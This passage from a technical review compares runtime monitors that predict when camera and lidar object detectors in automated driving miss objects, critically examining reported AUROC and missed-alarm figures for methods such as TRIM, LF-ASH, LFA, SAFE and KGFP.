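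An AUROC of 0.9 is high for this field, but at its operating threshold the monitor still missed between 34% and 48% of the failures in these four settings. The detectors were also weak by current standards, with mAPs between 0.29 and 0.50. The number of confident boxes offers a simpler explanation for part of the KITTI result. As a warning of failure, this count had AUROCs of 0.128 and 0.110 on KITTI, so reversing its direction would give 0.872 and 0.890, about as good as the pooled statistics. On BDD the reversed count would reach only about 0.63, so the case for using the detector's internal activations is much stronger there.

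### How TRIM follows activations over time

A single frame does not show whether a scene is getting harder, as when a cyclist gradually disappears behind a parked van or the laser points on a pedestrian thin out. TRIM, the lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, therefore applies pooled statistics to short sequences of frames. It monitors a frozen CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects by their centres on a bird's-eye grid of the area around the car.

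1. While CenterPoint runs, TRIM copies the activation maps from three places: an early backbone block with 128 channels, a middle block with 256, and the "neck" with 256, where the detector enlarges its maps again before it predicts boxes.
2. It calculates five statistics for each map: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile and 95th percentile. With 640 channels, this makes 3,200 numbers per frame.
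3. It scales the numbers from each layer to a vector of length 1, so that a layer with large values can't dominate the others.
4. It passes the vectors of the current frame and the preceding frames to a temporal convolutional network, which outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object.

The percentiles reflect most of a map's values rather than its peaks. In the 100 × 100 example, both are 0 because the pedestrian's patch covers only 9 of the 10,000 cells. They would change if a filter responded over a large part of the scene.

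The temporal network first compresses each frame's numbers to 128 numbers and then slides two layers of filters along the sequence. It is causal, meaning it uses only present and past frames, as a monitor in a moving car must. The labeled nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so with a window of four frames, the estimate at 10 seconds into a scene uses the frames at 8.5, 9.0, 9.5 and 10.0 seconds. At the start of a scene, TRIM fills in the missing earlier frames with zeros.

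Only 13.5% of the training frames contained a missed object under TRIM's label, so the training procedure balances failing and failure-free frames to keep the network from doing well by always predicting success. The method adds little computing time. Calculating the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a high-end graphics card, and the best version of the temporal network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

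### What TRIM found

Yatbaz and colleagues tested the monitors on 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained a missed object. The best version of TRIM leaves out the neck and uses 1,920 numbers per frame.

| Method | Numbers per frame | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score, current frame | 1 | 0.436 |
| Highest confidence score, average of four frames | 1 | 0.423 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3,200 | 0.617 |
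| Trained network, one frame | 3,200 | 0.679 |
| Trained network, one frame | 1,920 | 0.686 |
| Trained network, four frames | 3,200 | 0.692 |
| Trained network, four frames | 1,920 | 0.704 |

The nearest-neighbour method measures how far a frame's statistics are from those of the 50 most similar failure-free training frames. It uses no trained network, so its score of 0.617 is fairly direct evidence that the statistics carry information about failures.

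Busy frames can make confidence scores worse than chance at detecting failures, as an invented example shows. Suppose the detector has a 5% chance of missing each object and a 30% chance of giving each object a score above 0.9. A frame with two objects then has about a 10% chance of containing a miss and a 51% chance of containing a score above 0.9. With ten objects, these chances rise to about 40% and 97%. A monitor that treats a high maximum score as a sign of safety will therefore rank the busy frames as the safest, although they are four times as likely to contain a miss.

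The same effect raises a doubt about TRIM. Activation statistics almost certainly reflect how crowded a scene is, and crowding alone predicts misses to some extent. Yatbaz and colleagues did not include the number of detected boxes as a baseline, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.704 is due to anything other than crowding.

Using four frames instead of one gives a real but small gain. Among 1,000 random pairs of a failing and a failure-free frame, the four-frame version would rank 704 correctly and the single-frame version 686. At 80% recall, the false-alarm rate fell from 53.5% to 50.2%. The two versions share their features, labels and training settings, and the four-frame result varied by only about 3 pairs per 1,000 over three training runs. But those runs all used the same 150 test scenes, so the variation doesn't measure how much the gain would change with other scenes.

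Most of the improvement comes from adding a second frame. With all 3,200 numbers, the AUROC rises from 0.679 for one frame to 0.694 for two, then stays between 0.692 and 0.697 for windows of up to eight frames. If failures built up over several seconds in a way these statistics captured, longer windows should have helped more.

### Which layers to summarize

Yatbaz and colleagues trained the four-frame version on every combination of the three layers.

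| Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Early block | 0.661 |
| Middle block | 0.694 |
| Neck | 0.637 |
| Early and middle blocks | 0.704 |
| Early block and neck | 0.667 |
| Middle block and neck | 0.685 |
| All three | 0.692 |

The middle block alone does slightly better than all three layers together. The neck's 1,280 numbers seem to add little new information and give the network more to overfit. Because this comparison used the test scenes, the best of its seven results, 0.704, is probably a little optimistic. The same version scored 0.736 on the validation scenes, which the team used for tuning. They attribute the difference to the particular scenes in each set, though tuning may also have contributed.

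*Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024) had also found, using lidar, that earlier layers improved failure detection but required more computation. One likely reason is that early feature maps have a finer grid, which helps with objects such as distant pedestrians that may return only a few laser points.

The evidence for camera detectors is less consistent. When Rahman and colleagues took the means of all the backbone's layers instead of only the last, the AUROC rose in three of their four settings but fell from 0.822 to 0.764 on KITTI with ResNet-50. Keser and Knoll, however, got an AUROC of 0.821 on KITTI by simply joining the means from four layers, compared with 0.793 for a learned monitor that used only the last layer. An engineer would have to test the choice of layers again for each new detector.

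### Warning before the miss

A monitor would be more useful if it warned of failures before they happened. To test whether TRIM could do this, Yatbaz and colleagues kept the same four input frames but trained it to predict the label of a later frame. With all 3,200 numbers, the AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead.

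A simpler explanation than foresight would be that misses last. If the detector misses a parked car now, it will often still miss it half a second later, so a monitor that recognizes the present failure will also score well on the future one. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and plan to study the onset of failures in future work. A stricter test would use only frames in which the detector has not yet missed anything and measure whether TRIM can predict the first miss.

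The loss of location may also limit TRIM's performance. Its label covers only the corridor ahead of the car, but its statistics cover the whole bird's-eye map, including the area behind the car. A strong response to a truck behind the car changes the maximum as much as the same response to a truck ahead. Cropping the maps to the corridor before pooling would remove this confusion, and some earlier lidar monitors by the same group filter activations by area. But a cyclist in the car's path and one at the edge of the corridor could still produce the same statistics.

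## The case for learning the features from the detector's activations

There are two reasons to learn a monitor's features from the detector's activations. First, activation maps retain where each filter responded, so a network that receives whole maps can distinguish a cyclist in the car's path from one at the edge of the corridor. Second, nobody knows in advance which activation patterns accompany a missed object. An engineer who chooses the mean and the maximum is guessing, whereas a network trained on failure labels can search for whatever pattern separates the failures in its training data.

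A learned filter can detect whether a wheel filter and a window filter respond in the same place, whereas pooled statistics are the same either way. In a scene of two cells, the maps are [4, 0] and [4, 0] if both filters respond in the left cell, and [4, 0] and [0, 4] if they respond in different cells. Suppose a learned filter adds the two maps cell by cell, subtracts 5 and replaces negative results with 0. It outputs [3, 0] in the first case and [0, 0] in the second. Training sets the filter's weights and the value it subtracts, so the engineer doesn't have to think of comparing the positions of wheels and windows.

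The drawback of learning the features is the number of weights to train. ResNet-18, the usual choice of monitor network, has 11.2 million, and KITTI provides only 1,500 or so training frames.

### Whole maps from the final layer

The simplest learned monitor is LFR (learned features with raw activations). It passes the activation maps from the backbone's final layer unchanged to a ResNet-18, and a small fully connected network classifies the frame as "error" or "no error". The monitor does not receive the image or the boxes. Yatbaz and colleagues trained it on KITTI and BDD images, labelling a frame as an error when its mAP was below 0.5.

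Failures can be scarce in such data. In an earlier study, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, counted about ten good KITTI frames for every failing one. To keep the network from simply never raising an alarm, they trained it with the focal loss, which for one frame is

−α (1 − *q*)^γ log *q*

Here *q* is the probability the network gives to the correct label, α is larger for the rarer label, and γ is a number the researchers tune. With γ = 5, the factor (1 − *q*)^γ is 0.00001 for an easy frame with *q* = 0.9 and 0.17 for a hard frame with *q* = 0.3. Training therefore concentrates on frames the monitor still gets wrong.

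Across three detectors and two datasets, LFR reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.86 and missed between 23% and 37% of the failures. It clearly learned something about when the detectors fail, although pooled statistics had a higher AUROC in five of the six settings.

### Removing the weak activations

One possible reason for LFR's modest results is that raw maps contain too much irrelevant detail. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection had found that simplifying the activations, a step they call activation shaping, helped an image classifier recognize unfamiliar images. Yatbaz and colleagues applied the same step to failure detection. For the activations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ of a frame, the rule is:

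*x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ if *x*ᵢ ≥ F⁻¹(*p*), and 0 otherwise

F⁻¹(*p*) is the *p*-th percentile of the frame's activations. For example, if the activations are [1, 0, 8, 2, 3] and *p* is 75%, the percentile is 3 and pruning produces [0, 0, 8, 0, 3]. The monitor LF-ASH (learned features with activation shaping) passes the pruned maps to a ResNet-18.

The team also tried changing the surviving values. Binarization sets each one to the sum of the original activations divided by the number of survivors, 14 / 2 = 7, which gives [0, 0, 7, 0, 7]. The monitor then put most frames in the same class. Scaling multiplies the survivors by e^(14/11), or about 3.57, which gives [0, 0, 28.6, 0, 10.7]. On KITTI, its AUROC ranged from 0.458 to 0.809 depending on the percentile. Pruning alone was much steadier, perhaps because it keeps the original activation strengths comparable between frames.

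These are the results of pruning for FCOS, the detector on which the team compared the settings:

| Share of activations removed | BDD, AUROC | BDD, missed alarms | KITTI, AUROC | KITTI, missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LFR) | 0.779 | 24.4% | 0.807 | 36.7% |
| 70% | 0.800 | 23.1% | 0.833 | 43.9% |
| 75% | 0.810 | 10.7% | 0.824 | 45.9% |
| 80% | 0.797 | 23.7% | 0.824 | 48.0% |
| 85% | 0.807 | 35.2% | 0.835 | 40.8% |
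| 90% | 0.801 | 26.1% | 0.841 | 49.0% |

Every setting has a higher AUROC than LFR, so that gain doesn't depend on choosing a particular percentile. The headline result on BDD, a fall in missed alarms from 24.4% to 10.7%, does, because at 85% and 90% the monitor misses more failures than it did without pruning. The team picked the best percentile for each dataset by AUROC and then reported the same figures as the method's performance, which probably overstates it. On KITTI, pruning increases missed alarms at every percentile. The KITTI rates all fit a test set with 98 failing frames, so the largest increase is from 36 missed failures to 48.

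With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, pruning again raised the AUROC on both datasets, by between 0.003 and 0.064. But Keser and Knoll, who used the missed-object label instead of the mAP label, found that pruning lowered the AUROC in three of their four settings and raised it by only 0.001 in the fourth. One possible explanation, which neither team tested, is that a small or distant pedestrian may cause only weak activations, which pruning could delete along with the clutter.

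Pruning also takes time. In the 2024 study by Yatbaz and colleagues, preparing the maps took 75 milliseconds per frame, compared with 3 milliseconds for running the monitor's network on a graphics card. A camera that records ten frames a second leaves 100 milliseconds for all the processing of each frame.

### Large failures and small ones

How well LF-ASH works depends heavily on how bad a failure has to be before it counts. The same study moved the mAP cut-off for YOLOv8 and retrained the monitor each time:

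| A frame fails if its mAP is below | KITTI, AUROC | BDD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| 0.5 | 0.920 | 0.818 |
| 0.6 | 0.841 | 0.798 |
| 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.750 |

The monitor is good at recognizing frames in which the detector has largely failed, but much worse at recognizing milder failures. Some of this decline may occur because changing the cut-off also changes the proportion of failing frames.

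A few KITTI frames that the team examined by eye fit this pattern. In one, FCOS and YOLOv8 missed a distant person close to other, correctly detected objects, and the monitor raised no alarm. In another, the detectors missed small, isolated objects, and the monitor detected the failure. In a poorly lit scene, Faster R-CNN missed two pedestrians and a cyclist, and the monitor again raised no alarm. These examples are hand-picked, but missing a lone pedestrian in the dark is the kind of failure that matters most.

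### A cascade over several layers

LFR and LF-ASH use only the backbone's final layer. Rahman and colleagues followed their pooled-statistics monitor with a network that learns from several layers. Yatbaz and colleagues adapted this network for their comparison and called it CLF (cascaded learned features).

At each layer, CLF averages the activations across channels to get a single grid of how strongly the layer responded at each position. A small convolutional network processes and resizes the grid, and CLF joins it to the grid from the next layer. CLF repeats this until the last layer. A classifier then receives the result as one long vector.

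CLF keeps the location of a response but discards which filter responded, while pooling does the opposite. In the two-cell scene, a wheel map of [4, 0] and a window map of [0, 4] average to [2, 2]. Two weak responses spread over the whole scene would give the same grid.

CLF's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.76, lower than LFR's in all four settings where Yatbaz and colleagues ran both. Averaging 2,048 filters into one grid probably discards too much information. The comparison isn't a fair trial of the original design, though, because they removed the part that combines features from successive frames and reduced the output from graded levels of performance to "error" or "no error".

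### How Layer Feature Attention works

Layer Feature Attention (LFA), which Keser and Knoll published in June 2026, also uses several layers but lets training decide how much each one counts. For a ResNet-50 backbone, it works as follows:

1. Average every activation map over its whole area. This gives one vector for each of the four stages, **f**₁ to **f**₄, with as many numbers as the stage has channels.
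2. Convert each vector to the same length *d* by computing **z**ₗ = LN(**W**ₗ**f**ₗ + **b**ₗ). Each stage has its own learned matrix **W**ₗ and offset **b**ₗ. LN is layer normalization, which puts the numbers in each vector on a common scale.
3. Add a fifth vector, the classification token, whose job is to collect information from the other four. Its starting value is learned and is the same for every frame. Each of the five vectors also receives a learned marker that identifies its stage.
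4. Pass the five vectors through one transformer block, in which attention mixes information between them.
5. Give the updated classification token to a small network that outputs a score for "error" and a score for "no error".

In the attention step, the block computes a query vector **q** from the classification token and a key vector from each of the five vectors. It multiplies the query by each key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

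**α** = softmax(**qK**ᵀ / √*d*ₕ)

**K** contains the five keys, and *d*ₕ is the length of the query. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose the scores are 0 for the token itself and 0, 1, 2 and 0 for the four stages. The exponentials are 1, 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 13.11. The third stage has a weight of 0.56, the second 0.21, and the rest 0.08 each. The block adds up information from the five vectors with these weights and updates the token with the sum. It runs several comparisons in parallel, each with its own queries and keys.

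Because the queries and keys depend on the activations, the attention weights can differ from frame to frame. A monitor could rely on an early stage in a scene with many distant pedestrians and on a late one at night. LFA is also small, with 1.8 million parameters, about a sixth as many as ResNet-18.

LFA learns how to weight and combine the layers, but its first step averages each map over space, so it can't learn where a filter responded or whether two filters responded together. It is therefore not a fuller version of LFR, and it tests only one part of the case for learned features, that we don't know in advance which activations matter.

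### How well LFA finds failures

Keser and Knoll tested LFA with Faster R-CNN and with DETR, which is itself transformer-based. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least one object. The percentages in the table are missed-alarm rates at each monitor's operating threshold.

| Dataset and detector | LFR | LF-ASH | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 (6.0%) | 0.887 (6.0%) | 0.912 (21.0%) |
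| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 (19.9%) | 0.772 (45.6%) | 0.842 (19.9%) |
| BDD, DETR | 0.774 (33.3%) | 0.770 (38.8%) | 0.805 (13.2%) |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 (4.2%) | 0.699 (6.8%) | 0.716 (3.1%) |

LFA has the highest AUROC in all four settings, by 0.017 to 0.049. The missed-alarm rates are less consistent. On KITTI with DETR, LFA misses 21% of failing frames, while LFR misses only 6%.

LFA may simply have had the stricter threshold. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and count the failures each one misses, but the paper doesn't report this.

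Keser and Knoll attribute the reversal to DETR's accuracy, which they say left few failing frames and very unbalanced labels. Their F1 scores fit poorly with that explanation. LFR's F1 score in this setting is 0.952. If that is the score for failures, as is usual, about 96% of LFR's alarms were correct. If failures were rare, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.891 could not reach that precision while catching 94% of them. The figures make more sense if most frames were failures. Either way, unbalanced labels can make the default threshold a poor choice.

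LFA has the lowest missed-alarm rate in the table, missing only 3.1% of failures on BDD with Faster R-CNN. But with an AUROC of 0.716, it must be flagging at least a quarter of the good frames to do so, and probably many more.

### Where the improvement comes from

Unlike a single-layer monitor, LFA uses several layers and weights them by attention. To separate the effects of these two differences, Keser and Knoll trained two simpler versions on KITTI with Faster R-CNN. One takes an unweighted average of the four converted vectors, and the other concatenates them.

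| Monitor | AUROC | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One layer (LFR) | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Four layers, averaged | 0.820 | 27.8% |
| Four layers, joined | 0.821 | 27.5% |
| Four layers with attention (LFA) | 0.842 | 19.9% |

Using four layers instead of one adds about 0.027 to the AUROC, and attention adds another 0.022. So more than half of the improvement comes from including the earlier layers, which doesn't require attention.

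The two simpler versions miss about 8 percentage points more failures than LFA, which leads Keser and Knoll to consider attention essential for reducing missed alarms. But LFR, with a single layer and no attention, misses exactly as many as LFA. The simpler versions may just have ended up with stricter thresholds, and the joined version has a slightly higher F1 score than LFA, 0.703 against 0.700. The ablation also covers only one dataset and one detector, and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.022 could be partly chance.

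The paper describes LFR in two ways, and the meaning of the first step in this comparison depends on which version the experiments used. In the description of the baselines, LFR averages each final-layer map. In that case, the rise from 0.793 to 0.820 mostly reflects the extra layers. In the passage on computing requirements, however, LFR processes the full spatial maps with a ResNet-18, as in the original design. If that is right, averages from four layers did better than one layer with all its spatial detail, which would count against the idea that monitors need to learn spatial patterns.

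### Earlier layers for lidar

The evidence for earlier layers is more direct with lidar. Yatbaz et al. suspected that the final layer would be a poor source of features for lidar detectors because a point cloud is mostly empty space. In their experiments, far fewer than 1% of the values in an activation map were above zero. Pruning therefore also has no effect, because the 75th percentile of such a map is 0 and no values fall below it.

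The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on activation maps from different points in two detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint. Both detectors first turn the point cloud into a flat grid of features, called the processed point cloud, and then pass it through a backbone. To combine the maps, they shrank the larger ones to the size of the smallest by averaging neighbouring cells, then stacked them all. A frame counted as a failure if at least one labeled object had no predicted box with an IoU above 0.7.

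| Input to the monitor | KITTI with PointPillars, AUROC | nuScenes with CenterPoint, AUROC | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed point cloud | 0.842 | 0.920 | 11.5 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 2.0 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.8 ms |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.929 | 2.0 ms |

The processed point cloud and the middle layer both beat the last layer on both datasets. The point cloud requires a lot of computation because its grid is so fine, but the middle layer requires hardly more than the last one. Stacking all three sources never beats the best single source, though it comes close with little computation.

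The strong result for the processed point cloud is somewhat at odds with the theory behind these monitors. That grid is computed before the backbone runs, so it can't show that the backbone responded to an object that later stages discarded. A monitor that uses it must be learning mostly which scenes are hard, for example because they are crowded or contain objects with few laser points. This is useful for predicting failures, but a monitor could learn it without using the detector's internal activations.

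### Restricting the monitor to nearby objects

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) found in *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* that 98% of nuScenes frames contained at least one miss at the 0.7 IoU threshold, so an alarm for any missed object anywhere around the car would sound on almost every frame. The high AUROCs on nuScenes in the layer experiments therefore depend on a small number of frames without a miss.

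The team therefore counted only objects that lie at least partly inside an ellipse around the car. The ellipse reaches from 20 metres behind the car to 30 metres ahead and is 20 metres wide, a size they chose because it gave the best results. This reduced the share of failing frames from 98% to 75% on nuScenes and from 63% to 33% on KITTI.

They then compared two ways of training the monitor. In label-only filtering, the monitor receives activation maps of the whole scene and has to learn from the labels which area matters. Spatial filtering also deletes every laser point outside the ellipse and runs a copy of the detector's first stages on the remaining points. Both methods use the last layer of the backbone.

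| Dataset | Filtering | AUROC | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Labels only | 0.835 | 29% | 19% |
| KITTI | Labels and points | 0.738 | 29% | 36% |
| nuScenes | Labels only | 0.770 | 38% | 21% |
| nuScenes | Labels and points | 0.809 | 14% | 47% |

Deleting the distant points helped on nuScenes and hurt on KITTI. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because nuScenes covers all directions around the car, including a lot of irrelevant scenery that can interfere with the monitor, while KITTI's labels cover only the area in front. A drawback on any dataset is that deletion cuts through objects at the ellipse's edge.

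Another drawback of the monitor with deleted points is that it uses activations from a second run on a cropped point cloud, rather than those that led the real detector to miss something. The two sets of activations can be quite different near the edge of the ellipse. The second run also adds computing time, which label-only filtering avoids.

Even inside the ellipse, three quarters of the nuScenes frames count as failures. TRIM's label uses a narrower corridor and a looser 3-metre matching rule, and it marks only 15% of the test frames as failures for the same type of detector. Most of the difference must come from the rules for counting a miss.

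The group later combined the two ideas in *Multi-layer self-assessment with filtering for 3D object detection in autonomous vehicles* (2025). Keser and Knoll describe it as joining features from early, intermediate and final layers, and object that such a fixed combination can't adapt to how relevant each layer is. In their own ablation with cameras, replacing the joined layers with attention raised AUROC by 0.021. They leave the extension to 3D detection for future work.

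### Why the best layer varies

With lidar, early and middle layers work best in both the ResNet-18 monitors and the later TRIM experiments. With a camera backbone, however, LFA's attention gives almost no weight to the first stage and the most to the second stage on KITTI and the third on BDD.

The finer grid of the early layers may explain the lidar results, since coarser layers merge a distant pedestrian's few laser points with the empty space around them. A camera image has values everywhere, so even a small object gives the later stages a dense patch of pixels. For the two camera datasets, Keser and Knoll suggest that BDD's varied weather and lighting make low-level features unreliable. Rain and darkness change edges and textures a lot but should have less effect on filters that respond to whole objects.

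Both explanations are plausible, but neither has direct evidence. The lidar experiments used PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes, so the detector changed along with the dataset. The "middle layer" is the second of three blocks in PointPillars but the first block in CenterPoint, whose backbone has no equivalent of PointPillars' first block. The camera and lidar studies also used different failure labels, and a label that counts every small, distant object will favour fine-grid layers with any sensor.

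## Comparing the detector with a second network or with its training data

The monitors described so far use only the detector's own boxes or activations, so they can find only failures that are detectable in them. If a detector never learned to respond to people in wheelchairs, its activations around one may look much like those around an empty pavement, and a monitor with no other input has little evidence of the failure. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor needs knowledge from outside the detector. This could come from the training data, which indicate what the detector could have learned, or from a second network trained on different images.

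### Checking detections against the training data

Out-of-distribution detection assumes that a network works well on data like its training data and worse on other data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that several safety authorities, including the European aviation regulator EASA, stress the need for such detection.

One way to do this is to record the range of activations that familiar objects produce. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, do so for Faster R-CNN:

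1. Run the frozen detector on its training images and save 1,024 activations for each detected object, from a layer just before the output.
2. Within each class, sort the objects into groups with similar activations.
3. For each group, record the lowest and highest value of every activation. Together these ranges form a "feature box".
4. Widen the feature boxes until they contain 95% of the familiar objects.

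At runtime, the monitor flags a detection if its activations fit into none of the feature boxes for its predicted class.

This invented example uses two activations instead of 1,024. One group of training cars has values of 1 to 2 for the first activation and 2 to 3 for the second, and another group has values of 7 to 8 and 8 to 9. A new detection labeled "car" with the values (4, 5) fits neither group, so the monitor flags it. A single box around all the training cars would span 1 to 8 and 2 to 9, so the monitor would accept the detection.

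Wu and colleagues compared BAM with VOS, a method that retrains the detector with artificial outliers and models each class as one cluster. The table shows the share of unfamiliar objects that each method accepted as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar objects. The detector used a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Detector's training data | Source of unfamiliar objects | VOS | BAM |
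|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | COCO | 16.0% | 3.7% |
| KITTI | OpenImages | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| KITTI | PASCAL VOC | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| BDD | COCO | 48.9% | 37.8% |
| BDD | OpenImages | 41.9% | 31.3% |
| BDD | PASCAL VOC | 53.6% | 47.6% |

BAM did better than VOS here and in 16 of the 18 settings overall. With BDD, BAM still accepted a third to a half of the unfamiliar objects, probably because BDD's scenes are so varied that the feature boxes cover a wide range of activations. The check added 0.3 milliseconds to the detector's 40.8 on KITTI and 9 milliseconds to its 85.4 on BDD, where the class "car" alone had 7,000 feature boxes.

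The unfamiliar images are everyday photographs that contain none of the classes the detector knows, so every box the detector draws on them is wrong. They also look very different from road scenes, so an unfamiliar object in an ordinary road scene, such as a mattress on a motorway, could be harder to recognize as unfamiliar.

### Layers that react to unfamiliar objects

BAM uses a layer near the detector's output. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, instead use backbone layers that should react strongly to unfamiliar input because they combine two common design features. One is a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output and so helps to preserve differences between images. The other is batch normalization, which rescales each activation *z* using the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the training data. Leaving out two learned constants, the formula is:

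*z*′ = (*z* − μ) / σ

If μ is 10 and σ is 2, a typical activation of 12 becomes 1, while an unusual activation of 20 becomes 5. ResNet-50 has four layers with both features. For each detected object, SAFE crops the activation maps of these layers to the object's box, reduces each crop to one number, and passes the numbers to a small network that outputs a novelty score.

Training this network would normally require examples of unfamiliar objects. Wilson and colleagues make substitutes by altering the training images slightly:

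*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*)

*J* is the detector's error, and the sign of its gradient shows whether raising or lowering a pixel's value increases that error. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 120 becomes 128 or 112. The small network learns to distinguish the features of altered objects from those of the originals, so SAFE can be trained without unfamiliar objects or failure labels.

The results below are for a detector trained on BDD. "Accepted" again means the share of unfamiliar objects that pass as familiar when 95% of familiar objects do.

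| Method | OpenImages, AUROC | OpenImages, accepted | COCO, AUROC | COCO, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 0.594 | 77.6% | 0.749 | 60.9% |
| ViM | 0.865 | 53.8% | 0.872 | 54.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.884 | 44.5% | 0.875 | 47.3% |
| VOS | 0.885 | 35.5% | 0.869 | 44.3% |
| SAFE | 0.946 | 16.0% | 0.890 | 32.6% |

The Gram-matrix method records which channels tend to be active together and flags combinations outside the range found in training. ViM finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. The nearest-neighbour method works much as it does in the TRIM experiments, but on single objects.

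SAFE has the best results in every column, although its choice of layers matters less than the theory suggests. With a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, SAFE's four layers had an AUROC of 0.923 on OpenImages, compared with 0.899 for all 60 convolutional layers, but on COCO all 60 did slightly better, with 0.813 compared with 0.803. SAFE's figures for BDD are lower than BAM's, but the VOS baseline differs between the two papers, so the set-ups can't be identical.

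Like MetaDetect, SAFE and BAM score only the boxes that the detector outputs, so they can't reveal an object without one.

### Why novelty and failure differ

A monitor can avoid this limit by scoring the whole image for novelty. But even a perfect novelty score would not reliably indicate failure. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) showed this with image classifiers. Brightening the test images by a factor of 2 lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so if a monitor flagged every brightened image, about four out of five alarms would be false.

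The opposite error, accepting a wrong prediction because the image is familiar, is more dangerous. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector using the known origin of each image. In tests with images of new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. One of their classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong.

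The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a drive has 1,000 familiar frames and 20 unfamiliar ones, and the object detector fails on 100 of the familiar frames and all 20 unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch 20 of the 120 failures and miss the other 100, or 83%.

*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, tests a monitor on PolyYolo, a detector trained on the Cityscapes street images. The monitor uses the normal range of each activation in one of the detector's last layers and counts how many activations fall outside their ranges. It raises an alarm if this count is higher than for about 95% of a set of ordinary Cityscapes images.

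The monitor flagged all 100 test images from KITTI, although these also show a German city from a moving car. Hashemi and colleagues count this as a success, but they don't report how well the detector did on those images, so some of the alarms may have been false. Adding mild noise to Cityscapes images sharply reduced the number of objects the detector found, yet the monitor accepted 91 or 93 of 100 such images, depending on the layer. Hashemi and colleagues consider this noise less critical because the detector still found large objects, but the small objects in a road scene can include distant pedestrians.

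On familiar data, novelty is a poor predictor of where a detector fails. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether novelty methods could identify ordinary COCO photographs in which the YOLOv8 detector missed people. They fitted each method to the detector's features on images without a miss, then measured how well it picked out images with one. The AUROC was 0.525 for Gram matrices, 0.533 for ViM and 0.543 for nearest neighbours, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The nearest-neighbour baseline in the TRIM experiments did somewhat better, with 0.617.

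### Predicting which cars the detector misses

*Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to draw boxes around the cars a given detector is likely to miss, from the camera image alone. The method needs the detector's output only to collect training examples, so it works even when the detector's internals are secret.

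Yang and colleagues doubt that hand-designed features can describe missed objects. They checked the misses of two detectors against four common explanations: the object is at least 50 metres away, at most 25 pixels tall, largely hidden, or cut off by the image edge. More than 28% of the misses fitted none of them. Other hand-designed features might cover some of these cases, but the four common explanations are incomplete.

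The training set consists of the 5,184 KITTI images in which the SSD detector missed at least one car, with 13,265 missed cars in all. Missed cars cover only about 2% of the pixels, so a network trained on whole images could do well by predicting "nothing missed" everywhere. The network therefore has three outputs. One marks a region that should contain all the missed cars, another marks their centres, and the third gives their heights and widths. During training, errors in the predicted centres count only inside the marked region.

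On the held-out images, the network found 88.1% of the missed cars, and 81.95% of its boxes were correct. It found 1,703 missed cars, so it must have overlooked about 230 and drawn about 375 false boxes. Unlike the scores for the temporal and stereo methods, this recall covers every missed car in the test images, including those that appear nowhere in the detector's output.

The test favoured the second network in two ways. Every image contained a missed car, so the test didn't measure false alarms on frames where SSD found every car. SSD had also been trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, while the second network was trained on KITTI, so much of the second network's success may come from training on driving images. An ordinary car detector trained on the same KITTI data might have found most of these cars too, but Yang and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

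The network was also tested without retraining on nuScenes and on scenes from a video game, where adding its boxes to SSD's output improved the F1 score by 8.22% and 4.84% respectively. Some of what it learned therefore carries over to other roads, but these figures don't show how much of that is knowledge of SSD's weaknesses and how much is knowledge of cars.

### Measuring the angle between two networks

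Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), the method by Zimmermann and colleagues, uses the second network as a reference instead of asking it to find objects. The detector is YOLOv8 and the reference is DINO, which should have broader visual knowledge. Both networks stay frozen. For each image, KGFP does the following:

1. It takes YOLOv8's activation maps at three resolutions, brings them to the same size, lets attention exchange information between them, and adds them up.
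2. It divides the result into patches and passes them through attention blocks, which relate the patches to one another and then to DINO's summary of the image, a vector of 768 numbers.
3. One encoder reduces the patches to a vector of 64 numbers, **e**₁, and another reduces DINO's summary to a vector of the same length, **e**₂.
4. It computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and raises an alarm if the cosine is below a threshold.

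The cosine is

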